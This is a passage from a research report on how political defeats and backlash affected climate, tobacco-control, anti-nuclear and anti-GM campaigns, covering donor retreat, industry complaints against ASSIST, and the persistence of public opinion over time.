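A sympathetic agency could not guarantee stricter rules. In September 2011, with an election approaching, Obama overruled EPA scientists and shelved tighter smog standards, citing the weak economy. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, and it never took effect.

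Campaigners could also turn to the states. Republicans there were sometimes willing to work with them, but the party could punish state politicians for it too. Reid's energy adviser, Chris Miller, said he had urged environmental groups to build support among state officials, who could then have put pressure on senators. In California, eight Republican legislators voted in 2017 to extend the state's carbon market. One of them, Chad Mayes, lost his post as Republican leader in the state Assembly within six weeks.

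### Industry complaints against ASSIST

Tobacco companies made public officials afraid to work with campaigners without turning either party against tobacco control. They targeted the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST), which the National Cancer Institute ran with the American Cancer Society from 1991 to 1999. It paid health departments in 17 states to build local coalitions and promote measures such as smoking bans and higher tobacco taxes. The companies thought these coalitions could campaign in more towns than the industry could fight in.

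The tobacco industry accused ASSIST of illegal lobbying, although much of that lobbying was legal. At first, states could use ASSIST money to lobby state and local governments, but not Congress. In *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, White, Bero and colleagues reviewed about 1,350 documents from the companies' files and found 166 about strategy against the program. The companies and their allies used public records laws to obtain ASSIST's plans, searched them for possible violations, and then had shopkeepers, trade associations or friendly legislators complain. In Washington State, health officials spent 360 hours supplying more than 5,000 pages. A tobacconist then filed a 425-page complaint, and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, paid the legal fees.

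Investigators found few violations. In 1997 the federal health department's inspector general reported on eight ASSIST activities, clearing six and leaving one under examination. The eighth was a $1,470 advertisement in New Jersey about smoking in casinos, which the National Cancer Institute's auditors later decided was a proper expense. In Minnesota an ethics board dismissed 15 of 16 complaints.

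The result in Colorado is less clear. Walter Young, who directed ASSIST there, wrote that state officials had upheld only three minor violations. According to a Tobacco Institute document, a judge found that the health department had broken election law by using public money to support a tobacco tax. Young, who was also a defendant, recalled fearing that he would have to mortgage his house to pay for a lawyer. Colorado voters rejected the tax in 1994 by 60 percent to 40, after 72 percent had supported it in a poll the year before. The industry also spent more than $5 million opposing the tax, so we can't tell how many votes the accusations changed.

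The best evidence on how health departments reacted is *Tobacco industry allegations of "illegal lobbying" and state tobacco control* (Bialous, Fox and Glantz, 2001), which draws on interviews with project managers in all 17 states. The industry had filed formal complaints in four of those states, where work on tobacco policy suffered temporarily. Managers in 11 states reported some self-censorship, so at least seven states had held back without facing a formal complaint. States the industry had not targeted learned from the others and prepared for similar accusations.

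White and Bero (2004), in *Public Health under Attack*, likewise concluded that the industry had a "chilling effect" on ASSIST. The companies' files are better evidence of what the industry intended than of what health officials did, and in their longer study the researchers said they had not tried to establish causality. But in a 1995 memo, a Tobacco Institute executive reported that Washington's coalition had decided to avoid direct contact with state legislators during the legislative session, though it still planned to influence local ordinances. The executive was helping to run the campaign against ASSIST and may have exaggerated its success, but his account agrees with what the managers told Bialous and colleagues.

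The industry found allies in both parties. Orrin Hatch, a Republican, and Wendell Ford, a Democrat from Kentucky, tried to change the law so that outsiders could sue ASSIST's grantees. In August 1992, three Republican senators, including Mitch McConnell, complained to the health secretary in a letter that repeated several passages from an R.J. Reynolds memo almost word for word. A set of suggested answers for a press conference included the accusation that many ASSIST grants went to groups in the Democratic coalition, but this did not make tobacco control a lasting party issue. McConnell later sponsored the bill to raise the smoking age.

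ASSIST survived the complaints and received an extra year of funding in January 1997 (The Cancer Letter, *ASSIST Gets Extra Year Of Funding*, 1997). The government then merged it into a national tobacco control program at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the National Cancer Institute (2020), which calls most of its own history of ASSIST "qualitative and subjective". The campaign against ASSIST thus frightened many health officials for a time but did not end their cooperation with campaigners.

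### The split over the tobacco settlement

The tobacco campaigners' worst quarrel was with one another, over negotiating with the cigarette companies. In spring 1997 Matthew Myers, a lawyer at the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined private talks between the companies and state attorneys general. Myers thought a deal could win FDA regulation and marketing limits that Congress would not pass over the industry's opposition. Other campaigners, including the researcher Stanton Glantz and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, believed nobody had the authority to trade away smokers' right to sue. Many were furious that Myers had negotiated without consulting them.

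By 1998 the movement had two rival coalitions. Myers's group, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association wanted a strong bill and would consider some legal protection for the companies. The American Lung Association and its allies rejected any protection. Michael Pertschuk, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission and a veteran of the movement, argues in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that personal mistrust and poor leadership helped the movement waste an exceptional opportunity. Pertschuk knew the main participants and had worked with Myers, so his book is partly a memoir. The companies' advertising and the Senate's sixty-vote rule were also serious obstacles, and even a united movement might have lost.

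This split is only partly a backlash cost. The push for a settlement caused it, but the anger came from people who wanted stricter regulation, some of whom would have opposed immunity whenever it was proposed. The split still damaged the movement's ability to act, because legislators heard respected health groups contradict each other about the same bill.

The largest groups were working together again by 2004, when Myers's organization and the American Lung Association both supported the Senate bill on FDA regulation. They also backed the law Congress passed in 2009. That law gave the companies no immunity from lawsuits, so the former rivals could cooperate without settling their old argument. But the American Association of Public Health Physicians objected to the bill, which Philip Morris supported, and the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network withdrew its support in 2008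 because the bill exempted menthol from a ban on flavoured cigarettes.

### How long each loss lasts

An election can replace a hostile official within a few years, but the replacement may be no more willing to listen. Climate campaigners lost a House committee in 2011, regained one when the Democrats took control in January 2019, and lost it four years later. Replacing one Republican with another would have helped them little while the party's position stayed the same. Tobacco campaigners did not need a change of party, because individual Republicans could support them without breaking with their colleagues.

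A government can also close the office that dealt with campaigners. The Trump administration eliminated the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health in 2025, according to the Global Tobacco Index (2025), which tracks the industry's influence on government. The cut came more than 25 years after ASSIST ended and was part of wider reductions in federal health staff, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the complaints of the 1990s.

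In these two cases, broken alliances took six to nine years to mend. The tobacco period runs from the 1998 bill to the health groups' joint support for FDA regulation, and the climate period runs from BP's departure from USCAP to the new corporate campaign. Personal relationships matter here, but the tobacco alliance recovered while Myers was still a leader of the movement. His rivals needed a bill without the provision that had divided them.

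Legal limits on advocacy have lasted longest. In 1994 the Tobacco Institute took credit for an amendment that barred using new federal contracts to lobby state and local legislatures. ASSIST's original contracts were exempt, but its final-year extension was not. Since October 1996, Congress has also banned using federal health funds to lobby state legislatures. It has renewed that ban in annual spending laws and extended it to local governments in December 2011. The tobacco industry is only partly to blame, because some Republicans wanted to stop all publicly funded political advocacy.

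Thirty years later, the restriction still applies to health departments and charities that had nothing to do with ASSIST. Charities can lobby with their own money, within limits set by tax law, and officials may still explain the evidence for a policy. But White and colleagues report that some ASSIST staff wrongly believed the rules barred them from advocating any policy. Such a law can therefore deter advocacy that it allows, even when the officials it covers still sympathize with campaigners.

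## Donor retreat

Campaigners who cannot use federal money for advocacy depend more on private donors, who may also pull back after a defeat. A foundation might leave the field entirely, for example by moving its climate money to malaria research. It might instead abandon a tactic, by switching its funding from lobbying in Washington to protests, or a policy, by giving up on cap-and-trade while still funding work on vehicle standards. Only leaving the field reduces the movement's total income, but a group that specializes in an abandoned tactic or policy may have to close even if that total does not fall.

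American climate donors almost completely abandoned federal cap-and-trade after 2010. They changed their tactics less than their critics wanted, and there is little sign that they left climate work. The largest private donor to tobacco control increased its support in the years after the movement's worst defeat in Congress, and only later left tobacco control.

### Climate grants after 2010

Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, examined 2,502 grants that 19 foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. The grants totaled $556.7 million. Nisbet, a communication scholar, collected the data in 2016 from the foundations' databases, reports, websites and tax returns, and assigned each grant to one category based on its main purpose. The table gives a selection.

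| Main purpose of the grant | Amount | Number of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting clean energy in general | $52,229,817 | 318 |
| Opposing or limiting coal | $42,217,000 | 43 |
| Mobilizing the public on climate change | $23,315,000 | 33 |
| Climate policy, unspecified | $10,261,720 | 38 |
| Promoting or defending EPA climate rules | $5,389,287 | 12 |
| Promoting cap-and-trade | $500,439 | 2 |
| Promoting a carbon tax or carbon price | $239,100 | 2 |

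Cap-and-trade and carbon taxes together received about one dollar in every 750. Some of the unspecified policy grants may also have paid for carbon pricing work, but counting all of them would raise the share to only 2 percent.

Donors had spent far more on cap-and-trade before the bill failed. *Clear Vision for the Next Decade of Public Debate* (Nisbet, 2011) found $39.6 million in grants with a cap-and-trade focus from nine foundations between 2008 and 2010. We can't compare this total directly with the $100,000 a year donors spent afterwards, because Nisbet could put a grant in several categories and count its full value in each. But even if only a tenth of the $39.6 million went to cap-and-trade, donors were spending about $1.3 million a year on it.

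Staff at the Hewlett Foundation, one of the largest climate donors, explained the change in April 2013. They said that Congress seemed unlikely to pass a comprehensive climate law, so funders were supporting work in the states, abroad and with federal regulators, according to GiveWell's *A conversation about climate change at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2013). This shift counts as donor retreat because a political defeat prompted it. It probably harmed the movement less than the fall in grants suggests, because lobbying for a bill the House would never pass achieves little. Two large donors gave about $35 million to the Sierra Club's campaign against coal plants, many of which were already becoming unprofitable because natural gas was cheap.

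Donors were still willing to defend a climate law that already existed. In November 2010, four months after the Senate gave up, Californians voted on a measure that would have suspended their state's climate law, which later became the basis for its carbon market. Nisbet reports that the law's defenders raised at least $25 million, more than twice what the measure's supporters raised, and won 61 percent to 39. The money came from wealthy individuals and environmental groups, several of which had just lost the fight in Washington.

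Some donors returned to federal carbon pricing within about six to eight years of the bill's failure, but they funded advocates of a carbon tax rather than cap-and-trade. Gunther reports in *The failure of climate philanthropy* that the MacArthur Foundation began in about 2016 to support the educational arm of Citizens' Climate Lobby, which wants a carbon tax with the revenue returned to households. By 2018 Hewlett was funding two free-market think tanks that also favoured taxing emissions.

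The evidence for a change of tactics is weaker. Critics had urged donors to spend less on negotiation in Washington and more on organizing voters, and Nisbet concludes that donors responded. Besides the $23.3 million for mobilization on climate change, they gave about $20 million for mobilization on renewable energy and against fossil fuels. But these figures can't be compared with earlier ones, because the 2011 study combined mobilization with public education in one category, which totaled more than $32 million.

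Large national groups also received most of the new mobilization money. MacArthur gave $10 million to the Nature Conservancy, and Hewlett gave $8 million to the Partnership Project, which coordinates work for the big environmental organizations. Together these made up more than three-quarters of the grants for climate mobilization. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped lead the campaign for the bill, still received more than $13 million each. Some of the shift in funding had also begun before the defeat. Hewlett's staff told GiveWell that climate funders had started supporting ranchers, religious organizations and public health groups over the previous five to seven years.

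### Gaps in the grant data

The nine foundations in Nisbet's earlier study made $368 million in recorded grants over three years, or about $123 million a year. Eight of them appear in the later study, where they gave $341 million over five years, or about $68 million a year. At first glance, this drop suggests that donors were leaving the field.

Much of that fall may come from differences in the data. The earlier total includes about $30 million for organizations abroad and an unknown amount for American groups' international work, while the later one covers only work in the United States. Nisbet left the ninth foundation, Sea Change, out of the later total because it published too little about its grants. Records were also missing for three of the five years at Bloomberg's foundation, at least two years at the Wallace Global Fund, and one year each at the Schmidt Family Foundation and the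 Skoll Global Threats Fund.

The largest gap probably concerns ClimateWorks, a foundation that passes on other donors' money. Nisbet could find its grants only for 2011 and 2015. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* notes that he also left the $428.4 million other foundations gave ClimateWorks to distribute out of the main total, to avoid counting the same money twice. The total therefore omits any money ClimateWorks gave directly to American campaigners between 2012 and 2014. Nisbet thinks the $556.7 million total is probably a substantial underestimate. His data are good evidence of what donors chose to fund, but they can't establish whether total giving in the United States rose or fell.

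### ClimateWorks after the bill failed

ClimateWorks was the climate donors' most ambitious project. In 2007 six foundations published the report *Design to Win*, which urged philanthropists to triple their climate giving to more than $600 million a year and made cap-and-trade one of its main proposals. The Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations created ClimateWorks the following year to carry out the recommendations, and committed more than $1.1 billion to it. Hewlett's $500 million share was the largest grant it had ever made, according to the foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*.

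The new foundation paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mostly to develop a strategy. The strategy divided the world into six regions and five economic sectors, such as power and transport, and estimated how far emissions could fall in each combination. Staff called this grid the "Sudoku". *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) reports that ClimateWorks also invested heavily in the American cap-and-trade bill and in the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, which ended without a binding treaty.

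Hewlett and Packard later commissioned a 64-page case study of what had gone wrong. It found that ClimateWorks lacked a clear structure, failed to attract other donors, took too little notice of criticism and did not adapt to changing conditions. Gayle Peterson, who wrote it, called the project "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". The study itself was more mixed, describing the effort as both "brilliant" and "an epic failure", according to Gunther. The study became public only when WikiLeaks released the emails of John Podesta, a member of the ClimateWorks board.

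Most of these faults had little to do with a backlash. An organization that could not attract other donors or listen to criticism would have had trouble even if the Senate had passed the bill. The founders' pledges also covered only about five years, so ClimateWorks would have needed new commitments by 2013 anyway. The bill's defeat probably made the founders examine ClimateWorks' work more critically, but we can't tell how much money they would have given if it had passed.

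The founders rebuilt ClimateWorks instead of closing it. Charlotte Pera took over as its head in 2012, and that November about 20 people from the three founding foundations met to discuss what to do next. Their meetings grew into the Funders Table, where some 20 institutions compared plans. ClimateWorks gave up trying to direct the whole field and began tracking who funded what and paying for international work that others had neglected. ClimateWorks collected $170 million from donors in 2012, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Designed to Win Climate Policy Fights*. From 2016 it spent between $76 million and $94 million a year, less than half of what the founders had originally pledged per year.

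### The growth of climate giving

Total climate philanthropy grew much larger while ClimateWorks shrank. Hewlett's staff estimated that philanthropies spent about $500 million a year on reducing emissions in 2013. ClimateWorks, which now keeps the most complete records of climate giving, estimated that foundations gave between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion in 2019, twice as much as in 2015. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports that foundations gave $6 billion to reduce emissions in 2024, 30 percent more than the year before. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) also counts individual donors and puts the 2024 total between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion.

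These figures cover the whole world and many more donors than Nisbet studied, so comparing them with his $556.7 million would greatly exaggerate the growth. The totals could also have risen while American policy work declined. In 2020, only 12 percent of ClimateWorks' own funding supported work in the United States. But more than 70 percent of the foundation money meant for a single country or region in 2024 went to the United States and Europe, so donors did not abandon rich countries for poorer ones.

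Strong growth does not rule out a backlash cost, since donors might have given still more if cap-and-trade had not failed. New fortunes and worsening heat and storms would probably have brought in money whatever Congress did. Hewlett, the biggest early donor, may have reduced its climate giving. In December 2017 it promised $600 million over ten years for climate work, or $60 million a year, compared with the $100 million a year it had pledged to ClimateWorks alone in 2008. Foundations may give more than they pledge, so the real difference may be smaller. Any loss from the 2010 defeat was too small to stop the field from growing.

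A hostile government can also prompt donors to give. In 2018, while the Trump administration was preparing to leave the Paris agreement, 29 foundations pledged $4 billion over five years for climate work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*. Many of them hoped that cities, states and companies would act even if the federal government did not.

The second Trump administration has coincided with more visible withdrawals. In March 2025 Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organization, dismissed its policy staff in the United States and Europe. In February 2026 it stopped new investments from Catalyst, a fund of more than $1 billion that helped companies build their first large plants for new clean technologies. Bloomberg Law's *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026) links the halt to market pressure from Trump's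 attacks on climate policy. But Catalyst had already spent most of its money on ten companies, so it may have been nearing its end anyway.

Breakthrough Energy's departures came 15 years after cap-and-trade failed, and a different president's policies are a much more likely cause than that defeat. The departures also had little visible effect on total climate giving. Menon and Dooley report early signs that it held steady or grew in 2025. Still, policy staff lost their jobs, and their allies lost work they had relied on.

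### The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation

Many foundations were wary of tobacco control from the start. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (1996) reported that the controversy made it hard for many of them to decide what to do. Steven Schroeder became president of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, at the start of the 1990s and was surprised at how little it was doing about smoking. He met resistance when he raised the issue with its board. This caution predated the 1998 tobacco bill, so backlash from that fight did not cause it.

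Schroeder persuaded the board, and the foundation put nearly $700 million into reducing smoking between 1991 and 2009, according to Open Philanthropy's draft history of the program, *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013). Its largest project, SmokeLess States, supported coalitions in almost every state. In 1996 the foundation also gave $20 million to start Matthew Myers's group, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

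The foundation kept funding tobacco control after the 1998 tobacco bill failed and campaigners fell out over Myers's negotiations, which suggests that political defeat and controversy did not frighten it. In 1999 it gave the Campaign $50 million, its largest grant ever to a single organization, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005) reports. The following year it gave SmokeLess States more money and told the coalitions to work only on changing policy.

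The foundation withdrew later, under a new president, Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, who decided in 2003 to wind down the tobacco programs and concentrate on childhood obesity. SmokeLess States ended in June 2004, but the withdrawal was gradual. The foundation gave the Campaign another $14 million over three years, and a successor program supported groups in 33 states until 2010 (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, 2012).

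The campaign's success probably made it easier for the foundation to leave. The share of eighth-graders who had tried cigarettes fell from 49 percent in 1996 to 28 percent in 2004, and 38 states had raised their tobacco taxes in the last few years of that period. But the foundation seems to have left mainly because its new president was interested in another health problem. The timing doesn't suggest a backlash, since the foundation had increased its support after the defeat and left only when the campaign was going well.

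Open Philanthropy reports that the laws the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's coalitions had helped to pass were likely to last, but that the coalitions tended to fade once the foundation's money ran out. Adult smoking rates stopped falling between 2004 and 2009, but we can't confidently blame the foundation's exit. Its own retrospective, *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011), says the foundation's contribution can't be separated from those of its partners, and state governments were also neglecting prevention.

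The states had enough money to replace what the foundation had given. In the ten years to 2008, they collected $203.5 billion from tobacco taxes and legal settlements but spent only $6.5 billion, about 3 percent, on preventing smoking and helping smokers quit, according to *A Decade of Broken Promises* (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, 2008). Their prevention budgets for 2011 were the lowest since 1999, even though tobacco revenue was rising (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, 2010). The 1998 settlement let legislators spend the money on whatever they liked, and a recession had left states short of cash. Competition for state money explains these cuts better than anger at tobacco campaigners does.

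Public money would not have fully replaced SmokeLess States anyway. It was one of three national programs that supported state tobacco coalitions, according to the National Academies, and the other two used federal funds. Neither federal funds nor the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's grants could pay for lobbying, but the foundation required its coalitions to raise matching money from other sources, and that money could. When the program ended, the coalitions lost both the grants and the requirement that had brought in money for lobbying.

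### Dependence on a few donors

A group that relies on one donor can fail even while its field is growing, and this is a danger in AI safety too. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation supplied $10 million of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' annual budget of about $15 million. In 2004, the foundation's new grant provided less than $5 million a year, leaving a gap of more than a third of the budget. William Corr, the Campaign's executive director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation's generosity had left the group without a very active fundraising department.

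The Campaign survived and played a prominent part in winning FDA regulation in 2009. It had advantages that few state coalitions shared. It was nationally known, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association supported it, and the smaller grant gave it three years to find other donors.

Climate groups were also vulnerable to losing a few large donors. Four of the 19 foundations Nisbet studied supplied 52 percent of the money, and 20 organizations received $230.4 million. Nisbet describes that amount as more than half of the total, but it is 41 percent. The Skoll Global Threats Fund provided all of the $20 million recorded for the Alliance for Climate Protection, Al Gore's advocacy group. The Sierra Club received $48.9 million, and Bloomberg's foundation and MacArthur gave more than two-thirds of that for its coal campaign.

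Foundations that pass on other donors' money can make a group look less dependent on a single donor than it is. The Packard Foundation supplied nearly 70 percent of the $428.4 million that ClimateWorks received to redistribute. ClimateWorks in turn supplied about half of the $155.4 million that donors gave the Energy Foundation for the same purpose. A campaign funded by Packard, ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation would appear to have three donors, but a decision by Packard's board could reduce all three grants.

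New donors have their own priorities, so their money does not necessarily go to the groups that have lost funding. By 2020 climate giving had doubled in four years, yet ClimateWorks was cutting its support for the regional foundations it had long funded and planned to end it within a year or two. Its critics had complained for years that the same small circle kept receiving the grants, so the change may have been good for the field, but the regional foundations still had to replace the money.

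Relying on one large donor has one clear advantage when a cause is controversial. Schroeder had to persuade only one board before the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation could put hundreds of millions of dollars into tobacco control. The foundation kept funding the work through the defeat of 1998 and the quarrel among campaigners. A movement with many cautious donors might have lost several of them that year.

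## Lasting distrust of nuclear power and GM food

Most of the lasting hostility from the fights over nuclear power and GM food fell on the technologies and their makers, which helped the campaigners who opposed them. The two cases still show how long public distrust can last. The movements may have lost support later, if people who came to see the technologies as safe or useful blamed campaigners for blocking them.

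### American opinion on nuclear power

In 1976, 48 percent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 31 percent opposed it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's poll archive. Support was slipping before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. In October 1978, 56 percent of Harris poll respondents opposed a plant in their own community, a sharp reversal of earlier results, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*.

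The accident's effect faded unevenly. Before it, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 points in the Harris poll. Their lead fell to 1 point just afterwards and recovered to 19 in August. It dropped again when a presidential commission reported on the accident in October, and was 12 points in January 1980. The lead was therefore 25 points below its pre-accident level at first, 7 below in August and 14 below in January. The loss had a half-life of about two months if measured to August, but about eleven if measured to January. Even the longer estimate is uncertain, because support was already falling before the accident and some of the January loss might have happened anyway.

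Opinion did not recover as quickly from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. For the first time, a majority of Americans, 62 percent, opposed building more plants. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, reports that opposition was still 60 percent in March 1999. Rosa blames past accidents, the industry's misleading assurances about safety, cost and waste, and a wider loss of trust in institutions such as the Department of Energy.

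Many of the same people accepted existing reactors. *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that 57 percent favoured using nuclear energy in 1994, when Gallup's series began. The table separates three questions that are easy to confuse. Pollsters worded them differently over the years, so small changes in the results mean little.

| Question | Date | Favour | Oppose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
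| Building more plants | 1976 | 48% | 31% | HuffPost |
| | 1999 | 26% | 60% | Rosa |
| Using nuclear energy | 1994 | 57% | 37% | Gallup |
| | 2025 | 61% | 35% | Gallup |
| A plant in one's own area | 1978 | 35% | 56% | Resources |
| | 2001 | 34% | 63% | Gallup (2026) |
| | 2026 | 45% | 53% | Gallup |

Support for nuclear power has risen and fallen rather than growing steadily as memories of the accidents faded. In Gallup's series it reached 62 percent in 2010, but by 2016 a majority opposed nuclear energy. Gallup notes that gas prices were low in 2016 and that support rose again during the inflation after 2021. By 2025, 59 percent of Americans wanted more plants, up from 43 percent in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). People seem to accept more risk when they are worried about energy, so a new fuel crisis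 may raise support more than another decade without an accident.

*2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found 77 percent of respondents in favour of nuclear energy, the highest recent figure. Bisconti used an online panel and also offers advice on promoting nuclear power. Only 58 percent of respondents thought most people in their community favoured nuclear energy. Bisconti reads this gap as lingering stigma, but it may also mean people have not noticed how much opinion has changed.

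### Nuclear power and the parties

Republicans have long supported nuclear power more than Democrats have, but the size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question.

| Question | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 2025 | 74% | 46% | 28 points |
| Favour a plant in their own area (Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026)) | 2026 | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
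| Favour more plants (Pew Research Center) | 2025 | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026)) | 2026 | 54% | 38% | 16 points |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 2026 | 52% | 42% | 10 points |

The 28-point gap is partly due to the survey's method, since only that survey excluded independents who lean toward a party from the party figures. On most of these questions, the parties are closer on nuclear power than on any other energy source. In 2026, the gap on whether to put more emphasis on wind power was 59 points.

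Support for more nuclear plants rose by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2020 and 2025, so the gap between the parties hardly changed. Leaders of both parties were encouraging nuclear power by then. Joe Biden's administration committed more than $1 billion in 2023 to keeping existing plants open, according to Gallup, and Donald Trump issued four executive orders in 2025 to expand nuclear capacity. Democratic voters have been slower to support nuclear power than their leaders. In Gallup's polling on the use of nuclear energy, their support has never passed 54 percent.

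The anti-nuclear movement therefore left people distrustful of nuclear power, but that distrust did not become a firm test of party loyalty. The lack of such a test may have made it easier for politicians to lift restrictions, as the governments of Belgium and Switzerland have also done.

### Accidents, costs and protest

Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people blame for the decline of nuclear power in the United States. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to around 3 percent. Utilities usually aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41 percent more. Interest rates also reached about 20 percent around 1980, which made borrowing for a new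 plant very expensive. Their paper, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, concludes that such factors together did more than the accident to prevent new orders.

Construction costs had also been rising. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Even plants built to the same design became more expensive, although engineers had expected costs to fall with experience. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings.

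Safety rules were one reason for this. Engineers had to revise designs during construction as requirements changed, and inspectors slowed the work. But managers also organized the sites badly. Workers lost time because tools and materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded and different trades got in one another's way.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident, to estimate how much safety rules mattered. They attribute about 30 percent of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction. That may understate the effect of regulation, since another 30 percent came from research and redesign partly aimed at safety. The building accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in the period with complete figures, so the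 result may not apply to the whole plant.

Protesters could raise costs by delaying permits and demanding stricter rules, and sometimes they stopped a plant. In 1964, the utility Pacific Gas & Electric abandoned a reactor planned for Bodega Bay, California, after a six-year fight with residents and scientists. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) describes how public hearings and rival authorities in the American licensing system gave determined opponents many chances to obstruct. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. This suggests that local opposition raised costs, although those states may have differed in other ways.

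Countries with different policies had different results, but researchers disagree about what they mean. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that rising American costs reflected policy choices, because several other countries avoided such increases. Koomey in effect disagrees, noting that France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs, even though they had no accident like Three Mile Island. Japan kept its costs stable between 1980 and 2011, helped by supportive national policies. The comparison makes it hard to blame the technology alone, but it does not show how much of the American increase came from protest.

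The industry's competitors also took advantage of public fear. In a preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that fossil fuel interests gave more to congressional campaigns after Chernobyl. Members of Congress who received this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern absent before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches but did not speak more about other threats to public safety, which suggests that they were defending coal.

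Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made it harder for the American nuclear industry to recover. Protest mattered most at particular sites and in countries that voted on nuclear power. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) guesses, based on only a few hours' research, that protest raised the chance of Germany's final phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. More recently, cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand have helped close American plants, according to *Physics Today*.

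### GM food in Europe and the United States

European opinion turned against GM food between 1996 and 1999, with opposition rising from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, a larger effect than in the German nuclear case. Campaigners could put pressure on supermarkets, and shoppers saw little benefit in the new food.

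Opposition to GM food in Europe outlasted the EU's moratorium on approvals. In 2010, six years after approvals resumed, 61 percent of Europeans told Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, that GM food should not be encouraged, while 23 percent said it should. Concern may have eased since. In 2010, 66 percent said they worried about GM ingredients, and in 2019, 27 percent chose them as one of their main concerns about food. But the 2019 survey asked people to choose from a list, which would have lowered the figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

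Distrust has kept GM food off the shelves in the EU, but GM crops still enter the food supply as animal feed. EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal. European farms import tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year to feed animals, and much of it is genetically modified. EU rules do not require a GM label on meat or milk from those animals, so shoppers have little to react to.

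More than 90 percent of the maize and soya planted in the United States is genetically modified, yet many Americans distrust GM food. In 2018, 49 percent told Pew that GM foods were worse for their health than other foods, up from 39 percent in 2016. In an international Pew survey in 2019 and 2020, 38 percent of Americans called GM foods unsafe and 27 percent called them safe, while most of the rest said they did not know enough. In Italy, 62 percent called them unsafe.

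Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers about the health effects of GM food in 2016, so party loyalty cannot explain why the distrust lasted. The distrust had little effect on what American farmers grew because American campaigners never won the supermarket boycotts and national bans that European campaigners did.

### Fixed and changeable opposition

Some opponents of GM food say that no evidence would change their minds. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, surveyed a sample that matched the American population in age, sex and income. Sixty-four percent opposed genetic modification, and 71 percent of those opponents, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits.

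Absolutist opponents of GM food felt more disgust at the thought of eating it than other people did. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions, even after the researchers accounted for how people judged the risks and benefits. If many opponents react this way, studies showing that the food is safe will persuade few of them, and the stigma could last for decades.

Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues (2020) dispute this in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, arguing that people oppose GM food mainly because they think it is unsafe and offers them little. Someone who believes a food is dangerous may find it hard to imagine that its risks are tiny, and may agree to a ban "whatever the risks" simply to express strong opposition. The original survey also questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether they would have given the same answers later.

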